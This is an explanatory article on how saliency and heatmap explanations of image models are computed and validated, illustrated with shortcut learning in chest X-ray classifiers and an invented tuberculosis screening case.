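# Saliency and Heatmap Explanations of Image Models: What They Show and How to Validate Them for Public Decisions

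## Image models, heatmaps and the decisions they accompany

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output of a computer model. Warm colours usually mark high scores. On a chest scan, for example, a heatmap might show a red patch over a possible nodule. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for physicians, describes heatmaps as the most widely used form of AI explanation in radiology.

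### Image models and their scores

To a computer, a greyscale X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. An image model is a function that takes this grid and returns a number, the model score, for each class it can assign, such as "tuberculosis" or "enlarged heart". This is written $s_c = f_c(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the grid of pixel values, $c$ is the class and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Many models then convert the score to a value between 0 and 1, for instance with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The result looks like a probability but may not be an accurate one. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained three chest X-ray classifiers on top of one pretrained network, and in all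 three the scores failed to match how often patients had the disease.

Developers collect labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights, a small batch of images at a time, to match the scores to the labels as closely as it can. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in this way to return 15 scores per X-ray, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings. The labels don't indicate where in the image a disease lies or what a doctor would count as a sign of it, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label.

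This is also why nobody can explain a model's output, such as a high score for an X-ray, by reading its weights. In a paper questionnaire that gives two points for a long cough and one for weight loss, each weight applies to a named symptom, and the total is a sum. In a deep network, a weight multiplies an intermediate number that already mixes many pixels, the result passes through further layers, and the effect of one pixel depends on the values of others. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, attributed the difficulty to the lack of parts that people can understand separately, in networks that by then could be more than 200 layers deep.

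A post hoc explanation is an attempt to explain a model's output using a procedure that is run after training and is not part of how the model reaches that output. Most heatmaps are post hoc explanations. Some researchers would rather build models whose design exposes the basis of each output, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* argues that there is a strong case for preferring such models where they perform as well. Many of the tools now in radiology departments are not designed this way, so post hoc methods dominate in practice.

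### How scores become colours

Every heatmap is drawn from a table of attribution scores, which are numbers that a method assigns to pixels or regions of an image. Some methods calculate these scores from the model's internal gradients, and others do so by covering parts of the image. Turning the scores into a picture takes several more steps, each of which can change what a viewer sees.

Some methods return three scores per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, which the software has to merge. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), who worked with photographs of diseased barley, point out in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* that the merging rule can change what the heatmap means. Averaging keeps the sign, but taking the largest absolute value discards it, so evidence against a class looks like evidence for it.

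Other methods deliberately remove negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, a widely used method, to set every negative value to zero because they wanted to show only what raises the score for the chosen class. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. As a result, a region that lowered the score for tuberculosis looks the same as a region that made no difference.

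For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 14 by 14 values. On an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. If the original film was 35 centimetres wide, that square is 2.5 centimetres across. Software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. The soft contours of the finished heatmap come from this blending, not from anything the model found in the image.

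The most consequential step is probably the scaling. To fill the range of available colours, software commonly stretches each map between its own lowest and highest value:

$$h_i = \frac{a_i - \min(a)}{\max(a) - \min(a)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution score of pixel $i$ and $h_i$ is its position on the colour scale, from 0 (coldest) to 1 (hottest). Suppose the scores for one image run from 0 to 6 and those for another from 0 to 0.06. The hottest pixel in each image is the same deep red, with $h_i = 1$, although the largest score in one is a hundred times that in the other. Unless all its scores are equal, every image gets a hottest spot, even when nothing in it mattered much. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested this kind of scaling on maps for a planted tag and found that it substantially increased the activation on images without the tag. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes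 Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found raw Grad-CAM values so close to zero that dividing by them could give unreliable results. A single extreme value also pushes the other pixels towards the cold end of the scale, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

When a heatmap has its own scale, red means only that a region scored higher than the rest of the same image. Tětková and colleagues propose a common scale for a whole set of images, fixed at the 99th percentile of all their scores so that a few outliers do not determine it. The heatmaps can then be compared, although many will look pale.

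The last step is to colour the heatmap. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) gives a typical method in a few lines of code, which look up a colour for each grey value, add the coloured layer to the original image and rescale the sum. The choice of palette seems to matter little. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps in three palettes whether a model's prediction was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to guessing, and no palette did significantly better than another.

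### An invented screening programme

In a hypothetical screening programme, a public health office sends out vans with portable X-ray machines, and a model gives each chest X-ray a tuberculosis score between 0 and 1. When a score exceeds 0.5, an officer who is not a radiologist looks at the image, score and heatmap, then either recalls the person for a sputum test or closes the file. One woman's X-ray scores 0.71. Her heatmap has a single red patch, at the top of the lung on the left of the picture. The patch covers a faint shadow in the lung, part of the collar bone, and the letter R that the radiographer's marker leaves on the film to show which side is her right. A recall would mean a lost day's wages and some worry, but a missed infection could do her and her family much more harm.

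Real screening programmes work in a similar way. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* covers nearly two years of screening in Uganda, where software scored portable X-rays from 0 to 1 and everyone above 0.1 was due for a sputum test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, which reports on screening in Manila, explains that such software is appealing partly because it can support readers without specialist training. *Beyond accuracy* describes a tuberculosis product that outlines the lungs and shows its colours only inside that outline. On such a screen, the woman's red patch would stop at the edge of the lung, and the officer could not see that it had reached the letter R.

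### Four claims about a bright patch

The officer who sees red at the top of the lung may read any of four claims into it:

- The dependence claim: the model's output depends on this region.
- The feature claim: a named visual feature in the region, here the shadow, caused the output.
- The evidence claim: that feature is valid evidence about the person.
- The decision claim: recalling the person is right.

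A bright region does not even establish that the output depends on that region. If the officer had opened the file of a man who scored 0.03, his heatmap would also have shown a red patch because of the scaling. Some maps also plot something other than an effect on the output. Vision transformers, a family of image models, divide an image into patches, and components called attention heads weight those patches when they pass information on. Researchers often plot these weights as a heatmap. In a small preprint, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found one head that concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched that head off in a disease classifier, the predicted label changed in 10 of the 200 images, and no more often where the head had concentrated on the corner (4.9%) than where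 it had not (5.2%). Switching off two more heads as well also revealed no difference. They conclude that other components carry the same information. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if the classifier hardly used the text. Either way, the bright corner was a poor guide to how much the output depended on that head.

Now suppose the score does depend on the red patch in the woman's X-ray. When a technician covers the patch, the score falls from 0.71 to 0.20. The covered area includes the collar bone and the marker as well as the shadow, so the fall doesn't establish the officer's conclusion that the shadow caused the high score. If retouching the shadow alone leaves the score at 0.70, the feature claim is false, even though the dependence claim still holds. Real X-rays commonly have several features close together. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models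 for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, and a finer-grained method also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

A feature can also correlate with a model's behaviour without causing it. *DDxBasis* (2026) reports a chest X-ray classifier whose ranking of patients varied slightly with the rotation of the film. Its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, differed by 0.046, just under the threshold the researchers had set beforehand as a sign of reliance. Rotated films have black corners, so the corners were the obvious possible cause. Filling them in shrank them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the difference barely changed, to 0.051, so something else in those films was responsible.

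Suppose the marker produced the high score on the woman's X-ray, and replacing her R with one from another clinic lowers the score to 0.15. A feature claim is then true, though about a feature the officer never had in mind. The evidence claim fails because a letter on a film has no bearing on the condition of her lungs. A shortcut is a feature like this one, which predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the decision. This shortcut could have arisen because most of the tuberculosis images in the training set came from one hospital with its own style of marker.

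DeGrave and colleagues documented almost exactly this. One of their training sets, modelled on those in earlier publications, combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital with 408 X-rays with COVID-19 from journal figures and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. When they swapped side markers between positive and negative images, the model's output shifted with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. On X-rays from other hospitals, their models lost half their predictive performance.

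*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions. This definition is a little too narrow for decisions about people. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts, such as cues to a patient's sex or position, can carry over to new hospitals and keep accuracy high there too. Such cues are still shortcuts because they are not valid evidence.

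A model can detect a collapsed lung by relying on the chest drain used to treat it, but this shortcut finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own test of another network, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812), but the drain labels were unreliable, since three of the five "no drain" images they inspected did contain a drain. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) collects evidence that networks can also exploit image cues that are not obvious to people, including traces of age, sex and race. The officer cannot identify such a cue from a red patch on the heatmap.

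Finally, even if the shadow is the cause and is a genuine sign of tuberculosis, the recall can still be a mistake. The woman may have started treatment a month ago, in which case a screening test is of little use to her (the Ugandan programme offered screening only to people who were not on treatment). Or the cut-off of 0.5 may be badly chosen, and a heatmap gives no information about where to set it. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* treats the cut-off as a decision for the programme, since a lower one finds people whom a higher one would miss but requires more confirmatory tests.

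A correct decision does not show that the other claims are true either. If the woman has tuberculosis and the marker produced her score, recalling her is right, but the model may well miss the next patient with the same disease and a different marker.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two terms from the research literature help distinguish these claims. Plausibility is how right a heatmap looks to someone who knows the subject. Faithfulness is how closely the regions it marks match the regions the model's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language models, defines faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The narrower definition suits heatmaps because a map of regions can hardly represent a whole process. Under that definition, a perfectly faithful heatmap supports the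 dependence claim but does not settle the other three.

Either property can occur without the other. If the woman's score came from the marker, a heatmap with red only on the letter R would be faithful but implausible, and the officer would have good reason to distrust the model. A heatmap with red on the shadow would be plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* adds the practical problem that nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by inspecting it. The officer can judge plausibility by looking at the heatmap, but to judge faithfulness, someone has to change the image or the model and record what happens to the score.

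## How heatmaps are computed

A heatmap method takes a trained model, an image and usually a class, and returns a table of attribution scores. Methods differ in what those scores measure. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for a chosen class, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $a_i$ is the attribution score of that pixel.

### The gradient

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one image it behaves almost like one. The weights of this local approximation are the partial derivatives of the score, which together make up the gradient:

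$$a_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Software computes the derivatives by running the image through the model once, then using the chain rule to work backwards from the score to the pixels. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every pixel. A colour image has three per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, so their map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

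The gradient measures sensitivity at one point, which is not the same as contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a model that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map marks the input as unimportant, even though the score would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Researchers call this saturation. If the shadow in the woman's X-ray is much denser than a high score requires, making it slightly fainter barely changes the score, so a gradient map doesn't highlight it.

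Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists several refinements to gradient heatmaps. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over copies of the image with added noise, and guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network. The maps look cleaner, but multiplying by the pixel value leaves a zero gradient at zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that guided backpropagation also fails on saturated inputs.

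### Integrated Gradients and the reference image

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, adds up the gradient along a whole path rather than reading it at the end. The path starts at a reference image $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal and is often black, and leads in a straight line to the actual image:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

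In practice, software blends the reference image into the actual image in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. For each pixel, it then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's values in the actual and reference images.

In the example above, with reference 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the score. The interactive article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same pattern in a real network. As a photograph fades in from the reference image, the network's score climbs early and then hardly changes, so most of the attribution comes from very faint versions of the photograph.

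The attribution scores always add up to the difference between the two model scores:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the woman's X-ray scores 0.71 and a black image scores 0.01, the scores of all the X-ray's pixels sum to the difference, 0.70. Developers can use this property, called completeness, to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. The sum is a net figure because pixel scores can be positive or negative. When the researchers applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones.

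The method has a built-in limit because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is 0 wherever a pixel matches the reference image. With a black reference image, every black pixel therefore gets an attribution score of 0, however the model uses it. For example, a model might take a single pixel, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compute the score $f(x) = 1 - x$. A black pixel gets the highest score, 1, but its attribution is $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$. With a white reference image, its attribution is $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal stay unmarked. Air is dark on a chest X-ray, so a black reference image tends to give low attribution to the dark space left by a collapsed lung, even if the model relies on it.

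Giving black pixels no credit makes sense when black means that nothing is there, as in a photograph of an object on an empty stage, but not when darkness is itself a finding. Other reference images have their own drawbacks. A blurred copy of the image gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and so favours fine detail. Random noise will match some pixels by chance, so researchers average over several noisy images. The image that differs as much as possible from the original avoids such matches, but it still carries a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. A map from Integrated Gradients is always a comparison with one particular reference image, and readers need to know which one to interpret the map properly.

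### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer deep inside the model instead of on the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last of these layers because its patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects and still have a position. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, the method computes

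$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to feature map $k$, averaged over the cells of that map. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. A high value in a cell means that patterns that raise the score on average are strongly present there.

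The method extends class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only on networks that average their last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from those averages. In such a network, the weights are already part of the model, and the map's average before negative values are removed equals the class score, apart from any constant term. Most networks have more layers between the feature maps and the class scores, so the map can't be checked against the class score in this way.

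One limit is the coarse grid. Many networks end in a 7 by 7 grid rather than the 14 by 14 grid of the earlier example, which doubles the width of each cell on the film to 5 centimetres. The averaging step also loses information. Suppose the gradient for one feature map is +4 in one cell, −4 in another and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0, so the feature map drops out of the sum, although the score responds strongly to both cells.

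### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the model score as a quantity to be shared out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output, whose relevance equals the score, and move back one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ (its value times the connecting weight) and $z_j$ is the total that neuron $j$ received, then

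$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents huge values when $z_j$ is close to zero. Each input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds, and the procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The relevance in every layer sums to the model score, apart from what $\varepsilon$ and the network's constant terms absorb.

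This conservation rule does not fix the answer. Take a neuron with relevance 2 that received +3 from one input and −1 from another. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula above assigns them 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues also give a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

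With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the inputs get 2 and 0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, they get 4 and −2. Both pairs sum to 2, but they would produce different heatmaps. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints and note that several algorithms can satisfy them. Practitioners also mix rules within one network. For tissue slides, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes using the $\varepsilon$ rule for the final layers and the $\alpha\beta$ rule for the convolutional layers.

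Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection to LRP. They built two small networks that return the same output for every input, and LRP gave them different attributions. They argue that two models with identical behaviour should have identical explanations. That seems right for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the image, but someone tracing the computation inside a particular network might accept the difference.

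### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no calculus and no access to the inside of the model. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the procedure: slide a grey square over the image, and at each position record the probability that the model gives the correct class. For a region $r$,

$$a_r = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$$

Occlusion directly measures how a model's output changes when a grey square covers part of the image. In one photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball" because a ball was also in the picture. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response reacted to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the score more than covering the lettering did. The output therefore doesn't necessarily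 depend most on whatever causes the strongest activity inside the network.

Occlusion maps take a lot of computing time. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-by-224-pixel image has 625 positions, and the model has to score the image at each one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps could look very similar to occlusion maps while taking a small fraction of the computing time.

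Because occlusion covers one region at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose an X-ray contains two shadows and either is enough for a high tuberculosis score. Covering one leaves the other visible, so the score stays high. Both shadows therefore get an attribution score near 0, although the model depends on the pair. The size and colour of the covering square also affect the result.

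### LIME and SHAP on image segments

LIME and SHAP address this problem by covering many regions at once, in many combinations. Both first divide the image into groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture, called segments or superpixels.

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, approximates the model around one image with a simpler model that people can read. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out the image version in steps. A segmentation algorithm assigns each pixel to exactly one segment. The software then creates many copies of the image, each with a random selection of segments hidden behind a reference colour, and the model scores every copy. Finally the software fits a linear formula to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when segment $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

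$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2$$

Here $x_z$ is the partly hidden image, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. Every pixel in segment $i$ gets the weight $w_i$ as its attribution score. This weight estimates how much the model's score rises, on average over these copies, when the segment is visible.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the software's default settings of 50 segments and 1,000 copies. Fifty segments allow about $10^{15}$ combinations, so the fit uses only a tiny fraction of them, and another random sample can give somewhat different weights. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared the default segmentation algorithm with others on images from malaria diagnosis and found that the regions LIME marked differed. If one segment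 of the woman's X-ray includes both the shadow and the letter R, LIME necessarily gives them the same colour.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members. The software starts with no segments and adds them one by one. The contribution of a segment is the change in the score when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the score when only the segments in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ for the number of segments,

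$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

The model's output equals the average prediction plus the sum of all the SHAP values (*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, 2022). For an image, the score with every segment hidden commonly takes the place of the average prediction.

Nobody can compute this average over all orders for a realistic image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) therefore introduced Kernel SHAP, which fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME but uses a weighting $\pi(z)$ that recovers the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weighting and the Shapley weighting divide non-linear effects quite differently. Kernel SHAP also assumes that features are independent, meaning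 that one gives no information about the others. Segments of a chest X-ray violate this assumption, since the two lungs resemble each other and a rib continues from one segment into the next. As a result, the model has to score many images that no X-ray machine could produce.

### Attention rollout

The simplest heatmap for a vision transformer plots its attention weights, which control how much information the image patches pass to one another in each layer. Most vision transformers also have a class token, an extra slot that gathers information from the patches and passes it to the classifier. The class token's attention weights for the patches form a grid.

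A plot of the last layer misses whatever patches exchanged earlier. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows the weights through all the layers. It also allows for residual connections, which carry each patch's own information forward unchanged. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives a common version:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

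$\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the attention heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$. *GMAR* (2025) uses $\bar{A}^{(l)} + I$ in the product instead, which multiplies every entry of $R$ by the same constant and so gives the same heatmap after scaling.

Suppose that in a two-layer model, the class token attends only to itself in the first layer and only to patch P in the second, while P attends only to patch Q in the first. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token and 0.25 each to P and Q. Q gets weight even though the class token never attended to it directly.

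The numbers describe attention and omit most of what else happens in the network. Attention weights determine how much of a patch's information moves, but other parts of the model determine what that information is and how later layers use it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats "influence" in a rollout map as a property of the rollout calculation, not an exact account of how the transformer's internal values develop. Chaszczewicz goes further and says that interpreting attention weights as importance is ill-defined.

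### Maps for one class and maps for none

The gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LRP, occlusion, LIME and SHAP all compute a heatmap from $f$, the score of one class. If the officer switches the class from "tuberculosis" to "enlarged heart", the software starts from a different score and can return a different map. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP as a procedure that distributes the score of each possible class separately.

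Rollout's formula doesn't include $f$, so the method produces only one map per image. The officer would see the same red patch under "tuberculosis" and under "enlarged heart", and the map can't explain why the model scored one diagnosis higher than another. *AtMan* (2023) describes rollout as class-agnostic by default and notes that it doesn't take the model's output distribution into account.

A heatmap computed from the score for one class may still look almost the same for another class. Selvaraju and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical. They then multiplied guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM to get a sharper, class-specific picture, which they call Guided Grad-CAM. The stripes and whiskers in that picture come from guided backpropagation, which barely changes with the class, while Grad-CAM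 contributes only the class-specific coarse outline. Anyone with access to the software can check whether a map depends on the class by requesting maps for two different classes on the same image.

A heatmap can also change depending on whether it is computed for the raw class score or the probability. When a model divides its probability among several classes, the probability of one can rise only because the score of another falls. A heatmap for the probability of tuberculosis may therefore highlight a region that is only evidence against pneumonia. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores to avoid this dependence on other classes when they generated typical images of a class.

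### Two correct maps of one prediction

Different methods can disagree about one prediction without any of them containing an error. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two inputs, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and reference 0 for both. The score is 1. Their comparison covers Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, and the same arithmetic is easy to do for the gradient and occlusion:

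| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (SHAP) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |

A slight increase in $x_1$ raises the score and a slight increase in $x_2$ does not, so only $x_1$ has a nonzero gradient. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight path from 0. Setting either input to 0 reduces the score to 0, so occlusion assigns 1 to each input, and its scores sum to 2 although the output is only 1. The Shapley value is one half for each input, because the score rises only when the second input is added, and the result is averaged over the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own method's answer to the Shapley value here is somewhat subjective.

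If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two regions of an X-ray, one method's heatmap would have a single red patch and another's would have two of equal colour. Changing a single method's settings, such as the reference image, the LRP rule or the segmentation, has similar effects. The colours can also have opposite meanings. In the tissue-slide work with LRP, red marks evidence for a class and blue marks evidence against it, whereas the LIME maps in *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) use blue for evidence in favour and red for evidence against. An officer needs to know the method, its settings and the colour key to interpret a heatmap, but these details alone don't establish what can be inferred from the scores.

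### Heatmaps for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a new set of scores at every step rather than one score for "tuberculosis", so a heatmap has to explain one token or combine many. Each token also depends on the text before it, so after "the X-ray shows signs of", the name of a common disease is likely to come next whatever the image contains.

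Token Activation Maps (TAM) produce one heatmap per generated word and are designed to remove the influence of the earlier text. For each new token, the method estimates how much of the activation map comes from the preceding context, subtracts that part using a least-squares fit, and filters out the remaining noise. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) applies TAM to descriptions of paintings.

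Other methods combine the words into a single map. *GLIMPSE* (2025) computes the relevance of image regions for each token and then merges the maps, with less weight for tokens in which the model had low confidence. *DEX-AR* (2026) weights each token $t$ by how much more it relied on the image than on the text:

$$\delta^t = \max\big(0,\ \max S_{\text{img}} - \max S_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here $S_{\text{img}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ measure the token's reliance on the image and on the earlier text, and the inner maxima are taken over all layers and attention heads. A token with 0.6 for the image and 0.2 for the text gets a weight of 0.4, and one with 0.1 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.

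This weighting can hide errors from anyone who uses the answer to make a decision. In an example from *GLIMPSE*, a model's answer included the word "noodles", but the heatmap for that word marked a region with nothing like noodles in it. The word had little weight in the combined map because the model's confidence in it was low. The combined map therefore looks sound even though the answer still contains the unsupported word, and only the separate map for "noodles" reveals the problem. In one example, the relevance moved from prominent foreground objects to distant ones, much as a person would describe the scene, and the paper presents this as clear evidence of faithfulness. The resemblance is a reason to call the maps plausible, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful.

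*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation. A transformer's final output is a sum of terms, some of which come from a single earlier token through the attention layers. For each image patch, the method adds up the terms that lead directly from that patch to the score of the next word, drops negative totals and plots the rest. These values are already available when the model writes its answer, so the map needs no further forward or backward pass. The calculation leaves out any influence a patch has indirectly, through other tokens or other parts of the network. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work that found this indirect share to be minor, but they acknowledge that their maps may be less faithful than those made from gradients or by covering parts of the image.

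Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and the image may influence the answer mainly through that text. To trace this influence, Gong and colleagues multiply the attention weights between image and reasoning by those between reasoning and answer, a short form of rollout that they describe as heuristic. They then add up the maps of all the answer tokens. During training, they also reward the model for placing more of its map inside boxes that people drew around the relevant parts of an image. After such training, a map in the right place is partly the result of the reward, so it is weaker evidence that the model would have used that region without the reward.

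All four methods use values from inside the model. Gong and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights anyone can download. A public body that can access a commercial model only through the vendor's interface cannot compute any of these maps itself. It can still cover parts of an image and compare the model's answers. If the interface also returns word probabilities, the public body can use them to build an occlusion map.

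## Attribution scores and causal influence

Covering part of an image and comparing the model's outputs is a simple intervention, a deliberate change to one feature that someone makes to measure its effect. The causal influence of a visual feature is the change in the output when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. If $x_r$ is the part of the image that shows the feature, $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder and $x'_r$ is the replacement, then

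$$\Delta_r = f(x_r,\, x_{\text{rest}}) - f(x'_r,\, x_{\text{rest}})$$

This number depends on the replacement. Covering the shadow in the woman's X-ray with a grey square and retouching it into healthy lung are different interventions, so they can give different values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far an input is responsible for an output only makes sense after specifying what the input would be instead.

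### Influence on the score, association with the label and causes of disease

Janzing and colleagues also separate the true features of an object from the numbers that go into the algorithm. Normally the two match, but an auditor can change the numbers without changing the object. In this technical sense, the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

In the woman's case, an infection may have caused the shadow in her lung, the shadow appears on the film, and the model computes the score from the film's pixels. Erasing the shadow from the file might lower her score, but it would not change her lungs. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that treating a symptom can similarly change a model's output without affecting the disease behind it.

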